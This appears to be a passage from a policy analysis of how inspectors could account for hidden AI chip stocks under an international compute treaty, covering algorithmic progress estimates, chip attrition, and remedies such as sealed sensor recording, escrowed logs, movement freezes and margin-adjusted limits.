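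A government with a secret stock of chips does not need to make a profit from them, so it could keep them running long after a cloud company would have scrapped them. Efficiency would still matter, because the electricity the chips use becomes heat, which can reveal a site. At 1.4 kW each, 100,000 chips would need 140 MW. To keep every site below the 10 MW or so that satellites can reliably detect, the government would need at least 14 sites. It could get more computation from the same sites only by obtaining newer, more efficient chips.

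### How fast the declared stock grows

Recent estimates all put growth in the world's AI computing power at more than 2 times a year. Epoch AI found that the computing power of Nvidia chips grew 2.3 times a year from 2019 to 2024, after deducting failures. It estimates that the total for all makers tripled in 2025, and its November 2026 estimate for the latest year is 2.6 times. Emberson's longer-run estimate is the highest, at 3.3 times a year.

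These figures all measure computing power, so the model's declared stock of one million must be counted in H100-equivalents. If that stock grows 2.6-fold a year, it reaches 17.6 million in three years, and 91,000 surviving hidden chips would equal 0.5% of it. The share would be 0.75% at 2.3-fold annual growth and 0.25% at 3.3-fold.

Old chips may fall behind even faster at running AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, because new hardware also has better memory and faster links between chips, which a count of operations does not capture.

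But the country's declared stock may not grow as fast as the world's. Export controls could slow its growth, and an agreement might freeze it. If the declared stock stayed at a million chips, the hidden chips would still equal 9% of it after three years, because the uncertainty shrinks in relative terms only if the declared stock grows.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year. The table shows several estimates of this rate applied to 91,000 surviving chips, with each rate held constant for all three years.

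| Source | Yearly gain | Equivalent chips after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× (range 1.5–7.5×) | 1.4 million (0.3–38 million) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6× | 0.7–20 million |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 20 million |
| Epoch AI | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) | 91 million (0.7 million–11 billion) |
| MIRI | 20× (80% interval 2–200×) | 730 million (0.7 million–730 billion) |

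The estimates differ in method as well as result. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and focused mostly on the computation needed to run a model rather than train it. On that measure alone, the gain was about 3.2 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one scale of ability. Its estimate rises to about nine times a year, with a range of 3 to 40, for the most efficient models of their time.

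*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing AI capability falls. In the data for 2023 to 2025, it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how the author averaged the results, and the author expected a factor of about 20 in the following year. Catch-up is arguably the right measure for a hidden group, which could copy published methods and would not need to be first.

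The highest figures in the table are hard to believe. An efficiency gain of 10 times a year would compound to a millionfold over the six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which Epoch AI itself says "seems crazy" given how similar their designs are. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain came from better training data. Scale may explain another part. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, a newer design was 6 times as efficient as an older one in a tiny run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger.

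A hidden stock of chips cannot grow, so it would not benefit from any measured progress that came from developers moving to larger runs. This is a reason to prefer the lower estimates here. However, the evidence for this effect comes from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, which 100,000 H100s could perform in a fraction of a second.

The lower estimates may also be out of date, because most of the estimates in the table rest on data from before February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis published by the AI evaluator METR, found that since then the errors OpenAI's models make in predicting unseen code have been falling about seven times faster than in 2022–2025. This trend does not show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms rather than more computation or better data, so it cannot supply a rate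 for the model.

### Which result is most sensitive

Changing the average chip life from three years to nine changes the number of surviving chips by a factor of two. Varying the growth rate across its range changes their share of the declared stock by a factor of three. Moving across Epoch AI's full interval for algorithmic progress changes the equivalent number of chips by a factor of more than 15,000, because an error in a yearly rate compounds over three years. Even Tadepalli's narrower range gives a factor of about 125. This rate was also the largest source of uncertainty in his paper on whether AI could speed up its own development indefinitely.

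The direction of change in the hidden stock's capability is much more certain than the amount. The stock becomes more capable as long as algorithms improve faster than chips fail. If 7% of the chips fail each year, a yearly algorithmic gain of 1.08 times is enough, and if half fail within three years, 1.26 times is enough. Both are below the lowest yearly gain in the table, which is 1.5 times.

AI chips eventually fail. Under Epoch AI's default assumptions about chip lifetimes, a quarter of the original chips would still work after six years and about 2% after eight. With Tadepalli's central estimate, the stock's capability would peak in about the sixth year and then decline. These dates are rough because few operators have kept AI chips that long, but uncertainty about hidden chips would probably fade within a decade or so, while uncertainty about hidden plutonium would last longer.

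Whether inspectors should relax in the meantime depends on what they fear. The falling share matters if they fear that one country will overtake another, because better algorithms help the declared chips just as much. But if they fear that anyone at all might train a model above some dangerous level, only the rising ability matters. A hidden group might not get the best algorithms, since leading companies keep many of them secret. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, partly because a limit on computation becomes less effective as those methods improve.

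### Recording that continues under seal

Most remedies work only if governments arrange them before monitoring stops. The most direct remedy is to leave instruments running after inspectors leave. Simple data needs little storage. One power reading per second, at eight bytes each, comes to about 250 MB a year. Baker and colleagues describe power sensors and network monitors that could be added to existing AI chips, though both still have unsolved technical and security problems.

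The main weakness, as Iran's retained recordings show, is that a state holding the only copy can withhold it. One solution would be to encrypt the data as the instrument records it and split the key among, say, five custodians, any three of whom could decrypt the data under agreed conditions. The state then couldn't alter the recordings unnoticed or block their release on its own. It could still cut the power or smash the device, but inspectors would know when the record had stopped. If the record covered the first nine months of a twelve-month gap, inspectors would need to reconstruct only the last three.

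The state would give up a bargaining chip, and it would have to trust that the device did not contain a hidden transmitter. Power readings can also reveal when a company is training a model and roughly how large the job is. A live feed would be worse, because it would show an attacker which halls were in use and whether a strike had worked. Releasing the data only after several months would make it much less useful to an attacker while still allowing inspectors to reconstruct the history.

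### Copies of the logs held by someone else

Keeping a copy of the record abroad protects it against fire, bombing and later tampering. The foreign custodian would need an encrypted copy of the whole log, because cryptographic commitments can show that a log has not changed but cannot restore one that was destroyed. The custodian might be a neutral government, an international body or several institutions that each hold part of the key.

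Keeping a copy of the records would have been an easy precaution in some of the earlier cases. South Africa's plant records survived, but the IAEA later lost its own files on the day-to-day inspections. But a copy cannot correct an entry that was false when the operator wrote it, and it has no information on chips that never entered the register.

The main danger for the inspected state is that a leaked register would help a rival choose targets. Baker considers disclosing data-center locations manageable because nearly all countries accepted it for nuclear power plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Baker made this argument in 2023, and a government would weigh it differently now, after the attacks on Iran's declared nuclear sites and on data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine.

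The largest data centers are visible from space, so a leaked register would mainly expose small sites, the contents of particular halls, and the places where an owner had moved chips after an attack. Custodians could reduce this risk by holding serial numbers without addresses. Such a list would be almost useless for targeting, and inspectors could still use it to establish the opening stock after a gap, but they could not tell which site a missing chip had left.

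### A freeze on movement

If inspectors have to leave, the state could promise a freeze, under which no declared chip would move until they return. Any registered chip that later turned up elsewhere would then be a violation, and nobody could explain a shortage by pointing to sales or scrapping. North Korea's freeze worked this way from 1994 to 2002, when the fuel rods stayed in their pond under IAEA monitoring. Without monitors, inspectors would have to rely mostly on the state's promise, although satellites could check for heavy traffic at large sites.

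The commercial cost would depend on what the freeze covered. Owners could probably tolerate a few months without reselling or scrapping old chips, but a ban on deliveries would hurt much more. If computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, a country that received no chips for three months would end up with about 21% less than it would have had otherwise. It would be cheaper to let deliveries continue and have the makers report each chip's serial number.

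A freeze would be very hard to accept during a war, because the owner would have to leave expensive equipment exposed to missile strikes. Yandex moved its supercomputers after the October 2026 strikes, and few governments would have told it not to. A workable freeze would need an exception for emergencies, perhaps allowing the owner to move chips if it recorded their serial numbers before and after the move and gave a custodian a sealed note of the destination, to be opened only when inspections resumed. A dishonest owner could abuse the exception, but it would have to commit to a false list before knowing which entries inspectors would check.

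### Restart procedures agreed in advance

After the fighting of June 2025, Iran and the IAEA took eleven weeks to agree on how inspections should resume, and the agreement lasted ten weeks. If they had settled years earlier the order of visits, the reports due and the treatment of damaged buildings, they would have had less to negotiate. The United States and Russia could exchange data within weeks of New START taking effect because the treaty already specified what each side had to provide.

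For AI chips, a restart plan might require a written list of surviving, damaged and missing chips within two weeks. Inspectors would then visit undamaged sites and, after that, spot-check serial numbers of their choice. In the earlier invented example, a factory could have made 15,000 undeclared chips in a year, so each month spent arguing over the plan would raise the possible total by up to 1,250.

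A plan also needs a consequence for ignoring it. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so that other governments could respond without waiting for inspectors to prove that a banned training run took place. That would have made little practical difference with Iran, whose refusals the IAEA's board has already condemned, but it might deter a government that was undecided.

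The inspected state would no longer be able to trade access for sanctions relief or a ceasefire, which is probably why governments will resist detailed commitments. The state would also have to reveal the location of its surviving equipment when it felt most vulnerable. The plan could let it provide serial numbers first and withhold addresses until inspectors were in the country. Under New START, inspectors similarly named the base they would visit only after they had arrived in the country. If a site was under attack, the state could stop admitting visitors for a fixed period but would still have to send a written list.

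### Limits with a margin for unknown stock

Governments can also accept that some chips will stay unaccounted for and set the limits low enough to allow for them. If the parties could tolerate 250,000 chips in one country and 26,000 are in doubt, the parties could cap the declared stock at 224,000. As Russia's warhead declarations showed, an undercount matters much less when the declared total is well below the limit.

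This remedy requires no new data, so it gives an attacker no new information. But honest owners lose the use of chips because of hidden ones that may not exist. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, 26,000 chips are worth roughly $800 million, not counting buildings and servers. A margin that shrank as inspectors resolved doubts would at least give the state a reason to help them. A fixed margin would reward a state that had hidden chips, since it would lose the use of as many chips as an honest state but keep the extra capacity.

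Limits on training runs need a different kind of margin because of algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². They set the limits low mainly because nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce a dangerous model, and they expect negotiators to revise them. To keep the ability of permitted models constant for three years, negotiators would have to lower the 10²⁴ limit to about 6×10²² at Tadepalli's central rate of algorithmic progress, or to 10²¹ at Epoch AI's rate, which is below the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring.

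A lower limit restrains only the chips that inspectors can see. At 40% utilization, 100,000 hidden H100s could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. If only 2,300 of them still worked eight years later, those could still exceed it in less than two weeks.
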